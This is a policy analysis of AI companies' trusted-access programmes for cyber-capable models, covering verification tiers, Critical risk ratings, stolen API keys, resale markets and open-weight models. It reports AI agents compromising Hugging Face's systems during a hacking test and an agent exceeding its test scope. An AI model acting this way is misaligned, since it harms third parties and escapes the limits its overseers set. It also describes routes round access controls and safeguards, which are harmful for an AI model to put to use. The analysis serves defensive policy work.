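OpenAI began to check who was asking because the wording of a request often doesn't show whether the user is an engineer or an intruder. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot in February. Two months later, its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as the model.

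Verified users can get models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of requests for advanced hacking work. Approved defenders on the lower of OpenAI's two tiers get the same model without its outer filters, and that version responded to 2%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained for this work, responded to 95%.

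Removing the filters made almost no difference because the model itself still declined. The figures count responses and don't measure how useful the answers were. The requests also came from the most sensitive kinds of security work, so 2% probably understates how much the lower tier helps with everyday defence.

### The three programmes

| Programme and level | Who can apply | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
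| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations, governments | Reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to incidents, checking fixes |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration tests, simulated attacks, research into exploiting flaws |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Security monitoring, incident response, malware analysis |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Penetration tests and simulated attacks |
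| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations with an API or Enterprise account | Work that needs the fewest blocks, under the strictest checks |
| Google: Fairwind | Google Cloud customers, governments, security partners | Finding and fixing flaws, with some authorised simulated attacks |

OpenAI's pilot offered individuals an automated identity check and invited a limited set of teams to use more permissive models. In April, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The programme is now part of Daybreak, a range of security products, and by September it had thousands of users in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces.

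An individual applicant needs a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves the account holder is present at login. OpenAI then verifies the person's identity. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a longer process for organisations. The company Persona verifies the business, and OpenAI then decides whether it is eligible and suitable. Red customers must route logins through their own central sign-on system. GPT-6 Cyber, the newest specialised model, needs a separate approval and by default accepts API requests only from network addresses on an agreed list. Even after approval, the extra permissions stay off until an administrator turns them on for particular staff or projects.

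Approved users may work only on systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not resell the access or build it into a product for customers. OpenAI makes an exception for members of its partner programme, such as Accenture, IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike, which can use the models in security services and products. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that access to the model stays with the partner. A water company that hires one of these firms therefore gets the findings and the fixes without having to qualify for access itself.

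Anthropic started with two schemes. Project Glasswing, launched in April, gave Claude Mythos to organisations that secure the most critical software. The Cyber Verification Program gave vetted professionals lighter blocks on the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. In October, Anthropic replaced this arrangement with three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1 (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Until then, Anthropic had offered that model only to some verified American organisations, according to a post on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026). Higher tiers have fewer blocks but require stronger proof of identity and tighter security.

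Some requests remain off limits even to verified users. Cycode, a security company in Anthropic's programme, lists ransomware development and mass data theft among the activities that Anthropic does not unblock for anyone. In July, Anthropic put manipulating power and water processes in the same prohibited class as ransomware. If the new tiers keep that rule, a customer can get help testing a pumping station's security but not sabotaging the station.

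Google launched the Fairwind Program in September with more than 650 partners (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on each organisation's security history and ethical record. Only internal security teams may use the models, and the organisation must track what they do. Google also gave Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders first, without its hacking safeguards, and planned to release it to everyone else later (Zorz, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*). Fairwind members were also the first to get Gemini 4 Carbon (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*).

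### What a "Critical" rating changes

OpenAI rates its models for dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. A model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when a person gives it only a broad goal. OpenAI rated models including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber "High", the level below.

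On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, a model still in development. It paused any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules, such as isolated test environments and better protection of the model's files. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had turned previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system into working attacks.

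OpenAI says that a model at this level needs safeguards against malicious users who want exploits or a complete attack, and against the model itself taking harmful, unauthorised actions. The latter had already happened during a hacking test, when agents compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after that incident. For Astra, it added monitors that read the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task.

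The rating delayed Astra's release to the public but did not prevent it. GPT-5.6-Cyber has a lower rating, yet it is available only to Red customers. OpenAI's decision about access depends both on what a model can do, which the rating measures, and on how readily the model will do it for anyone who asks.

The public version of Astra helps programmers look for weaknesses in a design, review code and write fixes. OpenAI trained it to refuse requests for attacks, and it refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky. Its monitors can also interrupt harmless work, especially long tasks. When this happens in ChatGPT or Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), the user may have to review an action before the agent continues, while a task that runs through the API stops.

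Defenders have waited longer for the less restricted version of Astra than OpenAI first suggested. In September, OpenAI said that Astra's advanced security abilities would go to a small group of testers and then to Blue customers. At the end of November, Blue customers still had the standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra unless their organisation also had Red approval, and GPT-6.2 Astra always required Red approval. OpenAI was widening early tests through Blue, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026), but most Blue customers who wanted fewer refusals had to choose a less capable model, such as GPT-6 Sol.

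OpenAI set the threshold, tested the model and judged its own safeguards good enough for release. AISI's tests on Zero Energy support the rating, but AISI ran them with the safeguards off, so they don't show whether the safeguards were good enough for release.

### The head start

The main argument for trusted access is that defenders can find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good models. Shao reports that researchers used GPT-6 Cyber on two programs that people had been inspecting for years. They found 81 previously unknown, serious flaws in a major web browser, and developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of a widely used operating system, more than five times as many as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol.

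These numbers also support giving software makers access first, as Glasswing did. When a software maker repairs a flaw, every user can install the update, including a small waterworks outside Glasswing. But finding a flaw protects nobody until it is repaired, and Anthropic (2026) concedes that Glasswing's partners found many vulnerabilities without yet reducing the risk enough.

It is harder to show how much restricting access to the strongest models hinders attackers. The criminals and hacktivists in the known cases mostly used ordinary commercial models, so the restrictions would not have stopped them. Restricting access matters more for well-protected targets that only the newest models can break into.

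### Large firms and small utilities

The first members were mostly large organisations. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 companies and organisations that had signed up by April. Eight were banks or investment firms, including Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, and the other nine sold technology or security. None was a power or water company. One reason to choose such firms is that they have security teams that can use the models and report back. Another is that the security companies protect many others. But the choice also gave a head start to the organisations with the most resources.

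OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, most of it apparently for use within six months. Priority goes to water systems, electricity grids, local governments and other organisations short of security staff. OpenAI also began a pilot to train an initial group that includes water systems, working with MS-ISAC, which shares threat warnings and helps American public bodies respond to incidents. The participants at OpenAI's second meeting for utilities came from 40 states and Washington, D.C., and together served more than half of the US population. That is much better than none in April, although a few dozen large utilities could account for most of those customers.

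After the July attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free API credits, along with Daybreak access and technical help. OpenAI says teams used this support to check code and settings and to confirm repairs while the water kept running. Divided among the more than 100 systems that CISA counted, the credits come to less than $10,000 per system. That still buys a lot of model time, since a median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168. A small waterworks is more likely to lack people who can act on the results than to run out of credits.

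Anthropic and Google have their own ways of helping small operators. In October, Anthropic started a Critical Infrastructure Defense Program that offers models, threat research and on-site engineers to the people who protect operational technology. Google has funded 35 clinics that give free security help to more than 1,250 hospitals, school districts and municipal utilities. The clinics may be more useful to a small town than Fairwind, because Fairwind applicants must be Google Cloud customers and have an internal security team.

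Anthropic tells customers that they don't need its programme to review code, fix known problems or sort through security alerts, so utilities can also do this work without it. But a waterworks that wants to test its own controllers would need Red Team Access, because Anthropic classes such assessments with penetration tests. An engineer with a personal or small-team subscription can apply only for Defense Access, so the utility would need an API or Enterprise account and would have to pass the stricter checks.

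### Privacy and the power to choose

A verified defender gives up some privacy, because the AI company learns who they are, where they work and what weaknesses they are looking for. Anthropic requires members of its programme to let it keep their data, although an organisation that normally forbids this can set up a separate workspace. OpenAI's approval does not include zero data retention, and customers who have zero data retention generally need an additional safety-processing arrangement before they can use GPT-6 Cyber through the API.

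A utility's requests may contain network plans and a list of unrepaired flaws, which would be valuable to anyone who stole them from the AI company. The companies' case for keeping records to detect misuse is strongest for the models that refuse the fewest requests, because monitoring has to catch much of the misuse that refusals would block in other models. The case is weaker for an analyst who only wants fewer false alarms when studying malware.

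The companies also decide who qualifies. OpenAI wrote in April that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised clear, objective criteria such as identity checks. Its current rules leave more room for judgement. An applicant who passes the identity check may still not get access, and OpenAI also considers the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". By that measure, a security company with thousands of clients will look better than a rural waterworks, even if the waterworks needs access more.

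Commercial interests also complicate the choice. Shao cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that spending on AI security would reach $51.3 billion in 2026, nearly double the previous year's figure, and OpenAI sees this market as important to its sales. Google handles Fairwind applications through the staff who manage its cloud accounts. OpenAI says that a purchase or contract does not guarantee access, but a company that sells security products still has a reason to admit good customers first, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it has done so.

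### What a verified identity proves

A successful check shows that a person exists, and often that they work for a certain organisation, but not what they will do next year. Vitek Boden, who attacked Maroochy Shire's sewerage system in 2000, would probably have passed in November 1999, when he was an engineer at a contractor and had a good reason to work on the system's controls. After he resigned in December, his access to the model would have depended on whether the contractor removed him from its account.

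Verification would still have made some difference. A person who misuses an approved account leaves a record under their own name, which may deter them and would help investigators. A ban is also harder to evade when a new account requires another verified identity.

The check doesn't protect the account from thieves either. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2,000 approved organisations have five users each and that any given account has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being stolen in a year. The company should then expect ten stolen accounts a year. If it admits another 2,000 small organisations whose accounts are five times as likely to be stolen, it should expect 50 more. Wider access is fairer to small utilities, but it also gives thieves more ways in unless those utilities can protect their accounts as well as a bank does.

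This is why the companies now impose so many login rules. With OpenAI's physical keys, a stolen password is not enough to log in. According to the Korean forum post, Anthropic has told Defense Access users to adopt logins that resist phishing and to stop using API keys by 15 December 2026. Dropping API keys is worthwhile because they can be stolen, and the French-speaking hacktivist used stolen ones to carry out attacks for a month.

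Approval also does not prove that a user has permission to test a particular network. OpenAI relies partly on legal declarations, and its partners may agree the limits of each test with the customer. Even an honest user's agent can go beyond those limits, as in the experiment by Yu and colleagues. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. Such training may keep an agent within that scope, but the user sets it and can lie about who owns the network.

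## Where does access control fail?

People whom an AI company would refuse as customers can still reach its models by opening accounts under false names, using API keys stolen from paying customers, buying from unauthorised resellers, or using an account that somebody else has verified. Stolen keys are the hardest for the company to recognise, because the customer, the payments and the account's history are all genuine. There is no public case of anyone using disguised access to disrupt power, water or transport, but a hacktivist and several data thieves have carried out long campaigns with stolen keys.

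### False accounts

AI companies are responsible for screening new accounts, and the best public measure of how well this works comes from commercial copying rather than from attacks. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes how operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, used Claude's answers to train Alibaba's models. At its peak, the campaign ran nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, an average of over 800 per account. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, used a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. In the same week, according to CyberScoop, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused Chinese AI companies of systematically copying American models.

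Thousands of false accounts got past Anthropic's screening. Nobody outside the company can calculate a failure rate from that count, because it excludes the false accounts that Anthropic rejected. Bans also delayed the operators only briefly. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

A criminal gang or a lone hacktivist would struggle to maintain thousands of accounts, but one may be enough for an intrusion. Screening that stopped 99% of false accounts would ruin most campaigns to copy a model, which takes millions of answers, but it might make little difference to a small group that needed only one account.

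Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and ban the accounts together. This work falls on the company, mainly on its investigators. The method probably works best against large operations, since investigators have much less to connect when a person uses a single false account.

A model's safeguards also still apply after someone gets an account. Zhipu, another of the Chinese companies, tried to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to copying two other American models whose safeguards they considered weaker.

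### Stolen keys

An API key works for whoever holds it, so its security depends on the customer. Some customers expose their keys by accident, and criminals steal others. The French-speaking hacktivist relied on stolen keys for a month. According to Anthropic, the suspected ShinyHunters affiliate had a victim's key for about three weeks and used it to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The company says the group took every such key from customers and never got into Anthropic's own systems.

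Most of the evidence on the scale of AI access theft comes from victims' bills. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on thefts that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated for clients. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that some victims incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day. These victims included transport companies, although the thieves wanted AI access rather than control of vehicles or signals. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports total charges of up to $1 million for some businesses.

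A stolen key can leave a small firm with a bill it cannot pay. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG describes a three-person development team in Mexico that usually spent $180 a month. Thieves used the team's key to run up more than $82,000 in charges in 48 hours. KPMG attributes part of the damage to a default setting at the provider.

Okta, which sells login security, examined stolen data from 5,871 infected computers. Criminals had given the data away in August 2026 to advertise their paid service. It included 24 working API keys for AI services, or about one for every 245 computers, and 164 unexpired login tokens for Anthropic accounts. A login token keeps a user signed in, so a thief who has one may not need the password. Okta notes that other protections could still have blocked some of these logins. But this was a single free sample, and the criminals presumably kept more valuable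 data for paying customers.

*Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (Boero, 2026) reports that Amazon's network of decoy computers recorded a rise of about 800% in attempted attacks on companies' AI systems in six months. The figure includes many kinds of attack besides key theft, and because it comes from decoys, it doesn't measure how many attacks on real systems succeed.

Large bills on stolen AI keys are weak evidence that the keys were used for hacking. The largest usually come from resellers that feed thousands of users' requests through one victim's account, and many of those users are programmers who want cheap AI. An intrusion needs far less computing, so a thief who uses a key to attack a few companies may add too little to the bill for the key's owner to notice.

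### Why a stolen key is worse than a false account

An attacker with a stolen API key can use a model at the key owner's expense, whereas one with a false account has to pay or at least find a stolen card that works. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an automated attack service for sale on a criminal forum that runs on stolen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys. The seller claimed to have found 1,072 weaknesses on 199 systems. Bitsight, the security company that found the offer, could not verify this, but it expects criminals to start selling keys solely to run such services.

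The owner of a stolen key often can't get the money back. Unit 42 has handled cases that cost nearly $1 million and says victims have very little recourse. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) advises companies to treat their keys like credit cards. The comparison is useful but understates the risk, since a cardholder can usually dispute a fraudulent charge.

A stolen key also makes the attacker's activity look like the owner's. An AI company may be suspicious of a week-old account that starts surveying networks, but it has less reason to suspect a software firm that has paid its bills for two years and often runs long agent tasks. If the company does notice an attack, it will trace the activity to the firm, which may know nothing about it. If the attack is on a waterworks and the key belongs to a payroll company in another country, investigators have to rule out the payroll company before they can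 start looking for the attacker. Revoking the key may also interrupt the payroll company's service.

Stolen keys are riskier for an attacker than false accounts in one respect, because the key's owner may notice unfamiliar activity and cancel the key, whereas only the AI company monitors a false account. In the two campaigns that Anthropic describes, this either took weeks or did not stop the attacker.

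### Resellers and hosting services

An unauthorised reseller hides its customers behind its own accounts or stolen keys. Such services, often called transfer stations, do much of their business in China, where Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their models. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab found transfer stations selling access to Claude for as little as 10% of the official price, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off*. The services advertised openly on shopping and messaging platforms.

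Some resellers charge even less. In *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, Lenhard (2026) tracked 49 resellers and found a median discount of 97.8% at the cheapest. One package offered $3,333 worth of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $60. A business that bought access at the official price would lose money on these terms, so resellers make up the difference with stolen keys, false accounts or a cheaper model passed off as the one the customer ordered. According to David, Google's investigators believe that one service, which sells an "unlimited" plan for about $60 a month, runs on stolen keys.

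In some cases that Unit 42 handled, a reseller's customers were using a stolen key within minutes of its owner accidentally exposing it. Resale weakens bans, too. As early as September 2024, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* reported that thieves were selling access to people whom AI companies had banned and to buyers in sanctioned countries.

The AI company sees the combined requests of everyone who uses the reseller. Anthropic found that some of the accounts in the Alibaba campaign also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, two other Chinese companies. An attacker's requests could be mixed with those of hundreds of programmers in the same way. This makes it harder to follow one person's work over time, which is necessary for detection methods that look for a pattern across many requests.

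Buyers of resold access also take risks, whether or not they are criminals. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly supplied another model. The group also stole its customers' Claude logins and sold them to other resellers. A hacker who buys from such a group may get a weaker model than expected, and the reseller may keep a copy of every request.

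Some resold access comes from real customers who sell it willingly. *Who Are the Token Brokers?* (Lenhard, 2026) describes brokers who buy unused AI credits from start-ups and resell them. One broker told Lenhard that its account could spend $100,000 a day. The start-up has passed whatever checks the AI company made, and the AI company may never learn who uses the credits.

Hosting services create a similar gap, because a developer whose model runs on a cloud platform relies on the cloud company to know who the customer is. *AI Cybercrime Report Warns of Emerging AI-Powered Threats* (Underhill, 2026) summarises a July 2026 study by the security company ThreatDown, which found that underground services often sell mainstream models under another name or resell them through legitimate cloud hosting. The study does not measure how much of this trade leads to attacks.

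### What identity checks miss

AI companies have started asking some ordinary customers to prove who they are, not only members of trusted-access programmes. In April 2026, Anthropic said it would require some new users to show a government identity document and take a live selfie, according to Okta's *Free tokens for sale*. Anthropic can also demand verification later, when an account shows signs of unauthorised resale or of use from a country such as China, Russia or Iran, and it bans accounts that fail verification.

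If someone passes an identity check and later sells the account or lets somebody else use it, the name on file is real but isn't that of the person using the account. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, a summary of research published by ChinaTalk, reports that middlemen also hijack other people's identities for resale.

Anthropic found a clearer example while investigating a Russian-speaking criminal group. The group had stockpiled verified accounts on financial exchanges and online marketplaces. It also took over access that victims had verified themselves. These were not AI accounts, so the case does not show that Anthropic's own check fails. But AI companies rely on the same kind of evidence as exchanges do, and exchanges have had much longer to improve their checks.

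Identity verification doesn't protect against stolen API keys. The AI company can't run a face check on a program that uses a key, and if it asks the account's owner for identification, the owner will pass.

### The group that failed to reach an unreleased model

The same Russian-speaking group made the most determined known attempt to get a model that was not on sale. The group, which had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial platforms for money, compromised a company that supplies AI services and took that company's keys for several AI providers. In about four days, it attacked roughly thirty AI companies in a similar way. Its stated goal was an unreleased Claude model. It tried more than a dozen routes, and according to Anthropic, all of them failed.

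This is evidence that access control can work against capable criminals. The group had working keys and knew the AI industry, but its keys for released models did not give it access to an unreleased one, probably because permission to use such a model is attached to particular accounts rather than to every customer's key. However, this is only one group, and Anthropic is reporting on its own defences and can count only the attempts it knows about.

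Another group had more success in April. A handful of people in a private online chat reportedly got into the restricted model Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, with the help of a contractor's access. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that the group kept using the model, but not for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier. David Lindner, security chief of Contrast Security, pointed out that about 40 companies had the model, so probably thousands of people did too.

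The two cases are compatible because the criminals had to get in from outside, whereas the people in the chat group reportedly had help from somebody who already worked with Anthropic. Restricting access to a model reduces the number of people who can let an outsider in.

### Remedies and who would pay for them

The measures in the table are already in use to some extent, except that few resellers have to report who their customers are.

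| Remedy | Who bears the cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Keys that expire quickly or work only for certain tasks or networks | Customers, who have to adapt their software | Misuse before the key expires or within its permitted tasks |
| Spending limits and alerts | Customers, whose own service may stop at the limit | Attacks that need little computing |
| Scanning published code for exposed keys | Customers, AI companies and the sites that host code | Keys stolen from private computers |
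| Duties on resellers to identify their customers | Resellers, and honest buyers through higher prices | Sellers who already ignore the rules |
| Repeated identity checks | AI companies, and users in time and privacy | Stolen keys, and people who pass checks for others |
| Sharing information about bans between AI companies | AI companies, and users banned by mistake | Attackers who return under another name |

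Spending limits are among the cheapest of these and would have saved the Mexican team. At the average rate of the theft, a limit of $360 a month, twice the team's usual bill, would have stopped the charges in about 13 minutes. But $360 would also pay for two runs of GPT-6.2 Astra, with safeguards off, on the Zero Energy range at the median cost. A limit that saves a small firm from bankruptcy may still leave enough money to pay for a serious attack on somebody else.

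Short-lived keys do more to protect third parties. If keys had expired after an hour, the ShinyHunters affiliate would have had to obtain a new one about 500 times in three weeks, and each theft would have been another chance to detect the intruder. Short expiry times help less when the thief controls the account that issues the keys. Unit 42 also recommends limiting which networks a key works from, which would make many stolen keys useless to a reseller. A large company can make these changes across all its software, but a small utility that bought its software from a contractor may not know which keys it has.

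AI companies have a mixed incentive to pay for better protection. They lose money when a customer uses a stolen card, but when a thief uses a stolen key, they can charge the key's owner. Even so, according to Okta, some providers detect hijacked accounts, log the users out and remove their payment cards to limit the damage. If providers had to absorb fraudulent charges above a set amount, they would have a stronger reason to make limits and short-lived keys the default, though they would probably pass part of the cost on to all customers.

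Duties on resellers would work best where the reseller has something to lose. A developer can require an authorised reseller to verify its customers and can end the contract if it doesn't. The developer has no contract with a seller that runs on stolen keys, so its main options are to cut off the keys and ask the shopping or messaging platform to remove the advertisement. A legal duty would also provide little leverage over a seller in a country that did not enforce it. Anthropic advises customers to buy only through authorised channels, but a buyer who wants to hide from Anthropic will ignore the advice.

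Repeated verification would help most with transferred accounts, because a buyer who has to take a new selfie every few months can't easily pass as the original owner. More frequent checks shorten the time a sold account remains useful, but they also interrupt honest customers more often. Anthropic asks only when something looks suspicious, which spares most honest customers but depends on noticing that someone new is using the account.

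AI companies already share some of what they learn from bans. After finding a network of deceptive dating apps that used several companies' models, Anthropic passed the relevant details to the other developers. Routine sharing would make it harder for an attacker banned by one company to sign up with another. But a mistaken ban could then shut an innocent person out of every major service, so the companies would need an appeals process and a way to correct the shared records. They would also have to distinguish attackers from people whose keys had been stolen, because a list based only on account names would include the payroll company rather than the person who attacked the waterworks.

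## Do freely downloadable models make access control pointless?

Freely downloadable models limit how long access control works, but they don't make it pointless. On hacking tests, the best open-weight models of 2026 have matched the best closed models from about four to seven months earlier. Once a comparable model is free to download, blocking an attacker's request achieves much less. Until then, access control gives defenders time to fix their systems. It also affects most of the publicly documented attackers, because they used commercial models.

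### What a developer gives up

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Once a developer publishes them, it can't ban anyone from using the model, because running the files requires no account. It has no logs of that use, so it can't spot an attack spread over hundreds of ordinary-looking requests or warn the victim. Its classifiers check only what passes through its own servers. The training that makes a model decline harmful requests stays in the files, but according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, anyone who has the weights can often reverse it easily. Safeguards barely hindered the institute's own tests of recent open-weight models.

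The developer of an open-weight model also can't correct a mistake in copies people have already downloaded. It can publish a safer version, but people can keep using the old one and pass it on. By contrast, when Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic retrained a classifier, and the correction applied to every customer.

Open weights have advantages for a utility. A water company that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send an AI company its network plans or its list of unrepaired flaws. No one can withdraw the model either, whereas Fable 5's customers lost access for nearly three weeks in June.

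### What still limits the user

The most capable open-weight models are too large for a home computer. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Its page for the model gives the size as 2.8 trillion parameters and lists a data-centre server as compatible hardware. Even at half a byte per parameter, the files would take up 1.4 terabytes, more than forty times the memory of a laptop with 32 gigabytes. Smaller open-weight models run on ordinary computers but are less capable.

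Most people therefore use the largest open-weight models through a hosting company that charges for each request. The host knows who pays, can usually read the requests and can close the account, so it could apply many of the same controls as the developer of a closed model if it chose to. Someone who rents a server and installs the model on it reveals less to the company that provides the server.

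Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 gives the company some influence over businesses that host the model. TechInformed reports that some businesses offering K3 as a service must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. That agreement could in principle require them to check their customers. The requirement to sign doesn't apply to internal use, and a criminal would ignore it.

The user also needs a working harness and some skill. Harnesses are easy to find because programmers use them every day for legitimate work. Moonshot ran most of its own tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, in another company's harness. How much skill the user needs is less clear. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, said in June that people who know nothing about security generally can't use AI to find and exploit flaws, but people who know a little can. RAND's tests with Claude Code suggest that even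 less knowledge may be enough on practice targets. But those tests used a finished commercial product, and a beginner who has to set up a very large model may give up before reaching the first target.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The best evidence on hacking comes from UK AISI, which compared two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before. On The Last Ones, the institute's 32-step simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model nearly seven months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. The institute trusts the short tasks more because it has only a few simulated networks. For most of 2025, it had measured a lag of six to ten months.

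In July, UK AISI could not say whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that closed models had made in the spring. It answered that question in December with *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which found that the two models performed about equally on three new ranges with stronger defences, although neither completed the institute's hardest range. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, less than five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 to vetted organisations. Anyone could then download a model of similar ability, at least on these ranges.

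The lag can look shorter or longer in general tests. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that it has averaged four months since January 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached a given score to when the weights of a model with the same score became public. By that measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release. The lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December because no better open-weight model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

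*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open-weight models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers may have trained on the public questions, deliberately or not, so the shorter estimates probably understate the gap slightly.

The gap in ability between downloadable and closed models may overstate the practical difference for an attacker, though, because a closed model that refuses most hacking requests can be less useful than a weaker model that accepts them. Frenos's attack-planning scores may partly reflect such refusals.

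Lower prices also make downloadable models attractive. At the developers' advertised prices, UK AISI estimated that a full-length attempt on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro also made the least progress of the three. But on short tasks that it and Claude Opus 4.5 both solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

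In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If hacking followed the same trend, which the estimate doesn't establish, the cost of the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would fall from $168 to about $13 in a year. A utility's defenders would save just as much on each run, but they would still have to pay people to act on the results.

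### Does removing hacking data from training work?

Filtering the training data is one of the few safeguards a developer can apply before publishing a model's weights. In October 2026, Moonshot described doing this for Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company noticed that the model got better at finding and exploiting flaws as training went on. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in a later stage of training. It removed both from the version it meant to publish and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

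Moonshot then tested versions with and without the removal on its own set of real software flaws, allowing three attempts at each flaw. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives scores for two other open-weight models.

| Open-weight model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (the predecessor) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |
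| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The filter doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. The remaining improvement probably came from skills that programmers also need, such as reading unfamiliar code, testing an idea and correcting errors. A stricter filter would have to remove some of those skills too, which would make the model worse at the work Moonshot sells it for. This filter did little harm to the model's programming, since the released model came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of programming agents.

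If filtering the training data keeps a model from learning a skill, the model can't be prompted into using it, and teaching it that skill takes more effort than removing a trained refusal. Filtering is therefore worth doing, but UK AISI's December result shows that it achieved little here, because the filtered model was the one that matched Mythos 5.

Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid advancing what any model can do in hacking, and it says Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. That is a reasonable rule for one company, but each time a closed developer releases a better hacking model, the rule allows a better open-weight one three months later. Other companies also don't have to follow it. DeepSeek's model scored higher than the filtered Kimi, so anyone who wanted the missing ability could get some of it from DeepSeek's model.

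### Is a delay worth having?

Stamos made the best-known case against restricting Claude Fable 5 in June, while the model was offline because of the US export controls. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on the model, and Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* reports that he found no risks in Fable 5 that other public models, including Chinese ones, did not share. Anthropic's (2026) July test results support him, since Moonshot's older Kimi K2.7 was among the models that could identify the same flaws. Stamos was right on this point, because withdrawing Fable 5 deprived defenders of a useful tool while keeping almost nothing from attackers.

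Stamos's claim was about what Amazon had got Fable 5 to do, mainly finding individual flaws. In an interview, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026), he said that Mythos was probably the best model for finding flaws and was especially good at writing working attacks. He thought any restrictions should focus on the ability to write attacks. Reports that open-weight models had already caught up with Mythos that month were also exaggerated. Fortune (2026) examined one such report about GLM-5.2 and concluded that the model could find many of the same flaws but did not seem to match Mythos in everything.

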